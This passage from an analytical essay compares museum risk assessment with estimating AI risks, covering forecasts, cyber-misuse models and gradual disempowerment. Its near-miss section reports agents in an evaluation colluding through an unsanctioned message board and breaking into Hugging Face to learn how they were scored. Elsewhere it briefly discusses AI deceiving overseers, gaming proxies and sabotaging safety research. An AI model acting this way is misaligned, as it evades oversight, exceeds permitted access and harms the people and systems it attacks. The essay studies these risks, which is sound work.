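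The Institute labels scores from 9.5 up to 11.5 "High" and from 11.5 up to 13.5 "Extreme". Karsten found that disaster risks in these bands were prominent at all five institutions. A score of 9.5 means an expected loss of about 0.03% of the asset per century, so the labels make this finding sound more alarming than it is. The Institute based the bands on what a major national institution charged with preserving things for a century or more would probably expect of itself. A small museum might reasonably live with a High risk.

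At the archive and the science museum, the largest risk was slow decay rather than a sudden event. Both held magnetic tape, acetate film, colour photographs, acidic paper or other unstable materials that lose much of their value within a century unless they are kept cool. At the archive, decay outranked even a fire risk in the Extreme band.

One of the emergencies in the table was the end of a slow process. At the first historic house, a badly built back roof was expected to let in water, which would rot the joists until the roof fell in, perhaps under snow. Staff would experience the collapse as a sudden disaster, but the way to prevent it was to repair the roof years earlier. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which small harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down, follows the same pattern.

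The layout of an asset strongly affected its tornado score. The second historic house and the archive stood in areas with similar tornado risk, where a severe tornado would hit a given spot about once in 50,000 years. The house scored 9.7 and the archive 8.1, so the expected loss at the house was over thirty times as large. A single tornado could destroy the house and most of its contents, whereas the archive had spread its records over three buildings that one tornado was unlikely to hit together. The archive also didn't count the buildings as part of its heritage. Karsten had recalculated these scores because the original reports to the institutions overestimated the chance of severe tornadoes.

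Some of the scores may be too low, because they are logarithms and Karsten averaged the low, likely and high scores for each factor. Averaging logarithms understates a risk. The effect is small for fire in a poorly protected building, where the estimates lie close together. It is larger in Karsten's general model of an earthquake that topples objects without bringing down the building. The damage scores in that model are 2, 3½ and 5, which average to 3½, or a 3% loss of value per object. Karsten assumes that scores near the middle are the most probable and that the probability falls off evenly on either side. The average loss would then be about 8%, two and a half times as much.

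Local conditions, especially the building, seem to explain the contrast with the Canadian Museum of Nature better than the change of method does. Karsten cites two other museums that used Waller's method and found sudden events near the top. Fire ranked highest at the Denver Museum of Nature and Science, and at the Royal British Columbia Museum the category dominated by earthquakes affected the most collections.

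### Where the fire figures come from

Jean Tétreault of the Canadian Conservation Institute published the fire estimates in 2008, sorting museums into six *control levels* by how well they prevent and contain fires. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Control level | A typical feature | Years between fires | Fires that spread to the whole building | Years between whole-building fires |
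|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detectors | 140 | 26% | 540 |
| 2 | Fire-resistant walls | 140 | 19% | 740 |
| 3 | Fire doors | 160 | 0.07% | 230,000 |
| 4 | Sprinklers in storage | 720 | 0.01% | 7 million |
| 5 | Specialised staff | 1,500 | 0.006% | 25 million |
| 6 | Sprinklers everywhere | 2,800 | 0.001% | 280 million |

Both historic houses were at level 1. A fire there about every 140 years gives a frequency score of 2.9. The average fire, counting both small and large ones, would destroy about a fifth of the value, which gives a damage score of 4.3. Nearly everything was in one building, so the share affected scores 5, and the total is 12.2.

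The figures in the top rows of the table have some support from experience, but those in the bottom rows can't have much. Observing a thousand museums for ten years would give 10,000 museum-years of evidence, which is far too little to tell a disaster that happens once in 230,000 years from one that happens once in 50,000. The figures for the better-protected museums must therefore rest mostly on expert judgement about how fires spread.

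If one fire in a hundred at level 3 consumed the whole building, instead of seven in ten thousand, the total fire risk at that level would roughly double. Doubling a risk adds only 0.3 points on the scale, so it would seldom change the order of a list whose leading risks are far apart. But the example shows how weak the evidence is for the rarest catastrophes, even for museum fires, which have a record of past cases that an AI catastrophe lacks.

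### Why museum staff worry about dust

The Canadian Conservation Institute developed its method partly because museums seemed to be neglecting fires and floods while giving their full attention to slow processes, some of them trivial. Its manual suggests several reasons. Conservators look at objects, which show past fading and cracking but not the fire that hasn't happened yet. The collection is still there every morning, which makes it easy to believe that good luck will continue. Objects that burned or disappeared long ago are no longer there as reminders.

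Familiar remedies make this worse. Everyone in the profession knows that acid-free boxes and climate control are good practice, and a museum can buy them. It may then spend heavily on a marginal risk without asking whether a cheaper measure would reduce a larger one. The manual describes it as unlikely that museums are knowingly gambling on the rare disasters. It instead cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found that people make poor decisions in complex systems where feedback comes very slowly or very seldom. Dörner's account would predict neglect of very slow deterioration as well as of rare disasters, so it doesn't by itself explain why museums focus on dust.

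A 2013 flood in High River, Alberta, illustrates the problem. The Museum of the Highwood had recently moved its stored collection out of an attic, which a fire three years earlier had shown to be unsuitable, and into the basement of a community centre. Official maps placed the building in an area with about a 1% chance of flooding each year. The basement filled with water, nobody could begin salvage for two weeks, and only about 30% of the objects survived. Karsten calculates, with hindsight, that an assessment beforehand would have given the flood a score of 12, based on a frequency that was public before the move. The staff had not wanted to use the basement, but lacked a strong enough argument to prevent the move.

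Museums can also give sudden disasters too much attention. Protect Heritage, Waller's consultancy, argues in *Shocking museum damages and losses* that when a theft or fire is in the news, museums move resources from their largest long-term risks to whatever has just happened, and may end up with more total risk than before. The firm sells risk assessments, and it supports the claim with a list of disasters but no budgets. The manual's account of neglect likewise rests on its authors' experience with museums, not on a survey of spending. At the Canadian Museum of Nature, gradual risks were much larger than rare ones, so a conservator who worried mainly about slow damage would have been right.

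### Did the museums lose less?

None of this work measured a museum's actual losses before and after it ranked its risks. Waller compared one set of estimates with another, and Karsten's assessments were done only once. A single museum could hardly test the effect on fires directly, because a museum that can expect a fire every 140 years has a 93% chance of going ten years without one even if it ranks nothing. Slow losses would be easier to check, for instance by measuring the alcohol in a sample of jars every few years.

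Waller's comparison of the 1998 and 2003 rounds is the closest thing to a test. A score could change because the museum had reduced the risk or because its staff had learned that the old estimate was wrong, and Waller separated the two. When he added up all the changes regardless of direction, corrected estimates accounted for about 60% of the total and real changes in risk for about 40%. The corrections raised scores about as often as they lowered them, so they largely cancelled out. Nearly all the real changes were reductions, so they outweighed the corrections almost five to one in the net result.

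This is reasonable evidence that the collections became safer, although the museum was judging its own work with its own model. The evidence that the ranking made them safer is weaker, because there was no similar museum without a ranking to compare with, and some of the improvements might have happened anyway. Waller says managers committed more resources to preservation because the assessments gave them proposals to reduce particular risks instead of general requests for money. He also describes the new building as a tangible result of the analysis. He was head of conservation and had designed the method, so he was well placed to know this but not neutral.

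Karsten forecasts the effect of a remedy from American fire statistics, which indicate that sprinklers reduce the number of fires spreading beyond the room where they start by 44% in small houses and 47% in storage buildings. Applying these figures to the two historic houses and one of the archive's storage buildings cuts their estimated fire risk by nearly half. For one of the houses, an analysis of all the available remedies recommended sprinklers above anything else if the owners could find the money, which remained difficult.

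### How wrong can the estimates be?

A museum's risk estimates come largely from its own staff. In *Risk Assessment of Collections in Exhibitions at the Canadian Museum of Nature*, Muething, Waller and Graham (2005) describe an assessment of 1,498 specimens on display. The team sorted the specimens into 21 groups and examined 29 risks for each. They asked staff, for example, how long a sprinkler might run by accident before someone turned it off. They took earthquake frequencies from the national geological survey and information on roof leaks from the public works department. One facilitator reviewed all the answers for consistency, and the assessment identified seven priority risks.

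This consistency makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't show that another team would have reached them. In the Canadian Conservation Institute's anonymous votes, scores for the same damage differed by up to three points until people discussed them. That is about as large as the gap between the risk of fire and the risk of leaks in the building at the second historic house. A stricter test would have two teams assess the same museum without seeing each other's scores. The assessments described here didn't use that design.

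Jonathan Ashley-Smith, who headed conservation at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London for 25 years and wrote an early book on risk to museum objects, doubts that anyone can predict decades ahead. A risk assessment assumes that everything else will stay the same over that time. In *Risk management and uncertainty*, Ashley-Smith (2023) recalls that in 31 years the museum had five directors, stopped being part of a government department and shifted its resources toward fundraising and publicity. Ideas about what a museum is for were also changing, from keeping collections toward serving communities.

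Value is even harder to predict, because it can change when the object doesn't. Ashley-Smith's example is the Bristol statue of Edward Colston, a merchant and slave trader whom the city had honoured for his philanthropy. Ashley-Smith suggests that Colston's reputation had already reduced the statue's value to zero by the time protesters pulled it down and rolled it into the harbour. The link between damage and value is also uncertain. Ashley-Smith favours a curve, based on the prices of plastic action figures, in which slight damage reduces value a little, further damage reduces it a lot, and eventually no value is left to lose. An expert on art valuation told him that he had never seen evidence of such a curve.

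Ashley-Smith is fairly tolerant of errors in physical measurements, though. Humidity and temperature can vary enough within a single gallery to make objects in one corner deteriorate up to twice as fast as those in another. An error of that size is well under one point on the ABC scale, so it usually leaves a risk roughly where it was in the ranking. This argument holds for the rate at which a dye fades, but not for changes in what people value, which can reduce an object's worth to zero or multiply it many times over.

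In response to worries about uncertainty, the Canadian Conservation Institute says that its method informs decisions but doesn't make them. If an estimate is poor, the report should explain why, and the museum may decide to pay for better information before acting. The value pie is meant for only one round of assessment. According to the manual, institutions would otherwise rely on habit, general rules or visible improvements, none of which is clearly connected to preservation.

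That last point is persuasive, since a museum that buys acid-free boxes out of habit is also making a prediction, though an unwritten one. But people in a meeting can give a number more weight than its caveats, even when it is presented as advice. The reply is most convincing where an institution repeats the assessment, as the museum in Ottawa did. Ashley-Smith reaches a similar position. He recommends that managers stay alert and keep changing their plans as events unfold, but he still thinks that assessing risks can give them a sense of proportion.

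### Two governments that kept separate lists

Unlike museums, which have a single asset to protect, governments have to compare harms to quite different things. Two governments chose not to put all those harms on one scale.

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems, relying heavily on their own judgement where data were missing. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as spoiled crops and materials. No problem ranked high on all four lists. To merge the lists, the agency would have had to decide how many cases of cancer are as bad as a ruined estuary, a question of values that its scientists had no special authority to settle. Even without a merged list, it was clear that the agency's priorities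 followed public concern more closely than its staff's estimates of risk. The agency was putting much effort into hazardous waste sites, which its staff ranked fairly low for most kinds of harm, and much less into indoor radon and global warming, which they ranked higher.

The United Kingdom separates its risks by how fast they develop. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. Since 2025, a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, has covered chronic risks, which gradually wear down the economy, society or national security. The government separates the two because chronic risks mostly need long-term policy, while acute risks need plans that emergency services can carry out.

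AI fits awkwardly into this division. The 2023 edition of the register listed it among the chronic risks but noted that advances in AI had implications for both kinds. Its examples were an increase in harmful misinformation and, if the country handled the technology badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Separate lists help in deciding who should respond to each risk, but they are less useful to a treasury or a foundation with one budget because they don't show whether the largest chronic risk is bigger than the largest acute one.

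### Does a logarithmic scale escape the faults of risk matrices?

The National Risk Register plots its risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such grids can mislead. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can place very different risks in the same cell or rate the smaller of two risks higher. The errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and a matrix may then do worse than choosing at random.

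A simple risk matrix can give a sudden catastrophe and a gradual harm the same rating even when their expected losses differ greatly. Suppose one hazard destroys everything once in 1,000 years and another removes 0.001% of the value every year. The matrix might rate both "medium", the first because it is rare but severe and the second because it is constant but mild. Yet the expected loss from the first is 100 times as large. The ABC scale keeps this difference visible by scoring them 12 and 10.

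Rounding can bring the problem back. Take two risks scored to the nearest half point on the manual's scale:

| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years between events | 19 (scores 4) | 21 (scores 3½) |
| Value lost in each affected item | 7% (scores 4) | 19% (scores 4) |
| Share of the asset affected | 7% (scores 4) | 19% (scores 4) |
| Rounded total | 12 | 11½ |
| Total without rounding | 11.4 | 12.2 |

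The rounded scores put Risk 1 first, although Risk 2 is almost seven times as large. An assessor can avoid this reversal by calculating with decimals, as Karsten did.

Cox's other objections also apply to scores with decimals. He points out that people can't rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, because the rating depends partly on their attitude to risk. One person rates the likely outcome and another the worst one they can imagine. The ABC method reduces this ambiguity by having people give separate low, likely and high estimates, but someone still has to judge how bad each outcome would be. If two curators' judgements differ by a factor of a thousand, a score of 12.2 is no more reliable than a score of 12.

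## How well can the chance of a sudden AI catastrophe be estimated?

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so an assessor can't count past cases the way the Canadian Conservation Institute counted museum fires. An assessor can instead multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a disaster, ask people for forecasts, or reason from smaller incidents. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that researchers have so far made limited use of the risk methods other industries rely on.

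### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

The most detailed attempt to apply those methods to AI is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It calculates risk by multiplying how often something sets off a chain of events by the chance that the whole chain happens and by the harm at the end. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and governments.

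The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. In the cyber case, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, so the researchers kept nine that seemed plausible and representative. These range from a lone fraudster who alters invoices to a state that cuts off power to about a million customers.

The second step is to break each scenario into quantities that can be estimated. For cyberattacks, these are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To succeed, an attacker has to get through several stages, such as entering the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator privileges. The researchers therefore multiply the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If any one of several routes would work, they calculate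 the chance that at least one does.

The risk without AI comes third. In one scenario, gangs of about ten people steal a smaller company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The researchers started with roughly 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators, and assumed that about 200 are gangs of this size. They then kept only the share that attacks companies of the right size (40%), uses both theft and encryption (40%) and breaks in through a software flaw (29%), which leaves about ten gangs. The low and high figures below are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the last row is calculated from the two above it, assuming that 10% of attempts succeed.

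| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Successful attacks per year | 7.5 | 200 | 2,000 |

The highest and lowest values in the last row differ by a factor of 267, or 2.4 points on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors in the two inputs are unrelated, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true value spans a factor of about 60, or 1.8 points. This is the uncertainty for an ordinary crime with years of police and insurance data, and it does not include the uncertainty in estimating the damage or the effect of AI.

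Small modelling choices can matter as much as missing data. To estimate attempts from past cases, the researchers multiplied three or four successful attacks per person per year by ten members and divided by the 10% success rate, which gives about 350 attempts. But part of their evidence is the number of victims per affiliate of the ransomware operation LockBit, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole gang. If the three or four successes are per gang, the result is about 35 attempts, less than half the low estimate.

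The fourth step is to find measurements that show how AI changes these quantities. The researchers used two *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks, called Cybench and BountyBench. In the fifth step, experts estimate what each quantity would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of 50 combinations of quantity and task in the ransomware scenario, they gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again.

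Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so a language model playing five different security specialists supplied the other estimates. In the sixth step, a computer draws one expert at random, picks a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. This gives a spread of possible yearly losses.

With the AI systems of autumn 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also attribute them partly to the experts' tendency to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess does not change. That part of the decrease results from the method and is not evidence about how AI affects attackers.

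Human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. They agreed closely on probabilities, but the model's estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower, and the increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The average of the human experts' results was above the 75th percentile, so a minority of very bad cases accounted for much of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

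### From ransomware to catastrophe

Murray and colleagues believe that the method would also work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They do not claim this for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. An assessor who relied on this method alone would have numbers for some sudden harms but none for many gradual ones, which could easily make the sudden harms look better established than they are.

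The method is also weakest for catastrophes. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so the calculation probably understates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such risks separately. Their model also leaves out routes to harm that nobody has listed, as every such model must.

Dependence between steps can matter even more. Suppose a catastrophe requires five safeguards to fail, and each fails in 10% of cases. If the failures are unrelated, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But the first safeguard may fail because of something that also weakens the others, such as an AI system that has learned to deceive its overseers. If each remaining safeguard then fails half the time, all five fail once in 160 cases. That is 625 times as often, even though the first safeguard still fails in 10% of cases.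 The right remedy is to ask experts for the chance of each step given the earlier ones, but this requires them to imagine a world in which several safeguards have already failed.

In one check on the method, the researchers secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging for cybersecurity, where specialists have seen many attacks, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system permanently escaping human control.

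### Limits based on expected harm

AI companies word their published thresholds for dangerous capabilities so differently that outsiders can't easily compare them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate them into a common unit, the harm a model would be expected to add each year. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the result of the same calculation without AI. They scaled the total by how freely people can use the model, with public access counting as 1.

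One calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On illustrative assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. The calculation compares this with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a company would have to limit criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

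The added harm scales with the starting estimate, so it would be $13.6 billion at the low end and $136 billion at the high end. Public access exceeds the limit in either case. Whether restricted access would be safe enough is much less certain, because it depends on how often criminals get past identity checks and monitoring, and those rates are guesses. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders.

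The $1 billion in the law is for a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. About 73% of that total comes from phishing, invoice fraud and other cheap, common crimes. Under the definitions used for museums, these crimes are mostly a process, like the yearly snags in stored textiles. So the best-supported estimate of expected harm from AI misuse measures gradual harm more than sudden catastrophe.

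Anterola and colleagues base their actual limit on a model's capability rather than on the dollar figure. They propose that companies add safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. In tests published in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but they do show that the rate is above zero.

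The same calculation produced no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to observe how often they occur, how often they succeed or how many people they typically kill. Experts can estimate how likely a novice would be to complete each stage, but there is no record of outcomes to check those estimates against. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a defensible limit cannot be set without better estimates of the stages where physical work and hands-on skill still hold attackers back.

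They treat the automation of AI research differently. AI that speeds up its own development has no single victim or method of attack. It could make every kind of misuse harder to keep up with, and it could leave people in charge of systems they don't understand. They think modelling those pathways is "not currently feasible" because nothing like this has happened before.

They therefore propose a threshold of progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. This reconciles two company policies. OpenAI's policy refers to a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, and Anthropic's refers to a doubling, which they read as lasting a year. Three months at five times the normal speed gives a year's worth of extra progress (4 × ¼), as does a year at double speed (1 × 1).

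On a combined index of benchmark scores, Mythos Preview was 16 points ahead of an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend of 16, so it did not cross the limit. A regulator can use a speed limit like this to decide when to worry, but an assessor can't convert it into a yearly chance of catastrophe. Numerical estimates are thus harder to find the closer the outcome is to the sudden catastrophes that Bostrom had in mind.

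### Asking people for a probability

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 experts on various global threats and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The participants had incentives to persuade one another and months to discuss their reasons, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged.

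AI researchers gave higher figures in late 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The team asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities, so the choice of average changes the result almost threefold.

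Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked a different random group about the same outcome with no time limit, the median estimate was again 5%. When they asked another group about that outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause, so the respondents as a whole can't have been reporting settled, consistent beliefs. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

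Neither project's questions specified a sudden event. Extinction could follow decades of decline, and "permanent and severe disempowerment" includes a slow loss of human influence. An assessor who entered the 5% under sudden catastrophe and then scored gradual disempowerment separately would count part of the risk twice. The question about a tenth of humanity dying within five years comes closest to describing a sudden harm, though most such disasters would not be existential.

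### Does a good forecasting record help?

These forecasts also predate much of the recent progress in AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

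This is good evidence that many forecasters expected capable AI too late. Whether it should raise their estimates of catastrophe depends on why those estimates were low. A superforecaster who said 0.38% because dangerous systems seemed a century away now has a strong reason to raise that estimate. One who expected such systems soon, but thought that people would notice trouble and stop it, has learned much less, since a revenue figure or a mathematics score doesn't show whether they would. The misses are also not independent, because one unexpectedly fast period could have produced most of them.

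Nobody can score the forecasts of extinction in the same way either. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who gave extinction a 0.38% chance will have given survival 99.62%, and someone who said 3% will have given it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, even after 78 years. If extinction did occur, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Telling good estimates from bad ones will have to depend mostly on earlier signs, such as how often safeguards fail.

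### What a near-miss shows

One such sign came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

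The yearly chance of a catastrophe that begins this way is the frequency of such break-outs times the chance that one of them becomes a catastrophe. The incident provides a good deal of evidence about the frequency. Suppose an assessor had been 90% confident that break-outs on this scale happen once in 100 years and had given a 10% chance to their happening about once a year, for an average estimate of 0.11 per year. After seeing one within a year, the assessor should be about 88% confident in the higher rate, which raises the average to 0.88. If nothing else changes, the estimated chance of catastrophe rises eightfold, or 0.9 points on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Someone who already expected frequent break-outs would revise their estimate much less.

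The incident provides almost no evidence about the other factor, the chance that a break-out becomes a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one break-out in 1,000, an assessor would need about 3,000 independent break-outs with no catastrophe. The 700 agents count as only one case because they were working together in a single event. The attack was also many steps short of a global disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that separate evidence is needed for an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the loss of any chance of recovery. They decline to give a probability of extinction.

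Conservators can extrapolate from small fires to large ones because they have records of how often a fire spreads from one room to the whole building. Extrapolating is harder with AI, partly because both the agents and the controls on them keep changing. Companies may tighten their controls after a break-out, making the next one less likely, but more capable agents may get through controls that held before. An estimate based on the number of incidents in 2026 could therefore be too high or too low within a few years.

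### A range of two points or more

Spreading each forecast evenly over its period puts the answers on one scale. The frequency score is the A of the heritage method.

| Estimate | Average chance per year | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 0.7 |
| Median AI expert in the tournament: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 1.6 |
| Median AI researcher: 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | 1.7 |
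| Mean of AI researchers: 14.4% within 100 years | 0.16% | 2.2 |
| An imagined pessimist: 10% within ten years | 1.1% | 3.0 |

The group figures span 1.5 points, a factor of about 32, and including the pessimist widens the span to 2.3 points, a factor of more than 200. Individual answers spread further at both ends, and an estimate of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale. The rows also describe somewhat different outcomes, which accounts for part of the spread.

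An assessor who gives equal weight to the superforecaster and the pessimist should average their yearly chances, which gives 0.53% and a score of 2.7. Averaging their scores understates the risk, as it does for museums, and would give only about 1.9 here. Giving the pessimist only a 10% weight when averaging the chances lowers the score to 2.0, still far above the superforecaster's 0.7. The highest estimate largely determines the result unless the assessor has grounds to give it almost no weight. A careless or strategic pessimist can therefore raise the result a lot, so it is reasonable to demand that anyone offering a high or very low figure explain the steps behind it.

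Given such a range, an assessor can state which outcome each number describes, then run the whole comparison with both the low and high estimates to see whether the order of the risks changes. If a sudden catastrophe outranks a slow harm even at a frequency score of 0.7, the disagreement among forecasters doesn't matter for that decision. If the order flips somewhere between 0.7 and 3, the assessor can't say which risk ranks higher, but does know what to investigate. Asking the superforecaster and the pessimist for the chance of each step separately would show whether they disagree about when dangerous systems will arrive, whether safeguards will fail, or whether people could recover afterwards. Tests and incident reports could narrow some of those disagreements within a year or two, but priorities have to be set before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen.

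## How can slow AI harms be measured, and when do they become catastrophic?

Some slow harms may already have begun, so researchers can look for them in employment records, hospital results and conversations with AI systems. But these data alone can't show whether a small loss today will lead to a permanent one. Predicting that also requires an account of how losses build up, and published accounts differ on what assessors should watch.

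### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign can use trial and error to find which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't use it to find out whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning improves programs by trial and error, so it makes measurable goals much easier to pursue and widens the gap between our ability to pursue those goals and our ability to pursue the others.

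The damage comes through proxies, the measurable targets that institutions use in place of what people want. A police force might try to lower the number of reported crimes. It can do that by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and a powerful optimiser will use whatever works. Companies that pursue profit move from serving customers to manipulating them. For a while, people notice these failures and choose better proxies. As the systems grow more complex, this correction also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it to more machines with their own measurable targets. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will get richer for a time.

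Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a reason to doubt that this halfway state could last. He is responding to a later version of the idea, which he considers similar to Christiano's. Such a slow failure requires AI systems that are aligned well enough not to seize power but poorly enough to keep serving the wrong goals for years. In that time, people could have millions of very fast AI researchers work on the flaw. The researchers would fix it if they were reliable enough, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than a slow decline.

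Christiano's account suggests the reply that people would need some test of whether the repaired systems were better, and rewarding systems that seem trustworthy also rewards those that are good at seeming so. Davidson concedes that a middling level of alignment might persist if it is hard to specify what people would want on reflection. His objection is therefore strongest where people can check the results of a repair, and weakest for the hard-to-measure goals that worried Christiano.

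### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence that could happen without any AI system seeking power. They call an AI system or an institution *aligned* to the extent that it does what people want. They argue that institutions are fairly well aligned today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

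In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of the economy's output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that would weaken the link between people's work and their income. A firm that keeps close human oversight may then lose to a competitor that doesn't.

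Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on much of what people read could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers.

Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government financed by AI profits to *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. This is some of their best evidence, because such states exist. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police, so the comparison is better evidence for a loss of accountability than for a complete loss of human influence.

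When one institution steps in to correct another's failure, it can make a different problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody starves, but citizens now rely on a government that no longer needs them, so the economic remedy has made the political problem more dangerous.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever while they lose their say over where the economy and the state are going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run activity outbids them for land and energy. Data on income or crime would detect absolute disempowerment but could miss relative disempowerment entirely.

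The most direct objection is that people will own the AI. Davidson points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the human owners of capital, whose AI systems can invest it for them. A few people might end up with nearly everything, but that would concentrate human power rather than disempower humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, attributes a similar assumption to the economist Tyler Cowen. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will let their AI systems act on their own because close control is slow, and that those who refuse will lose business.

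In a reply beneath Davidson's essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author added that formal ownership can outlast control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that power slips away quietly.

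A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) asked why modern economies support so many people who do no paid work. One answer was that workers care about their relatives. If so, children and pensioners are supported partly because workers have bargaining power, which workers would lose in the gradual disempowerment scenario.

### Would honest AI advisers be enough?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could lose control if developers learn to build AI that is truthful and does what its user wants. Their AI assistants would warn them, and these few dozen people would have strong reasons to listen and could agree to change course. In notes he described as very rough, Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration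 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

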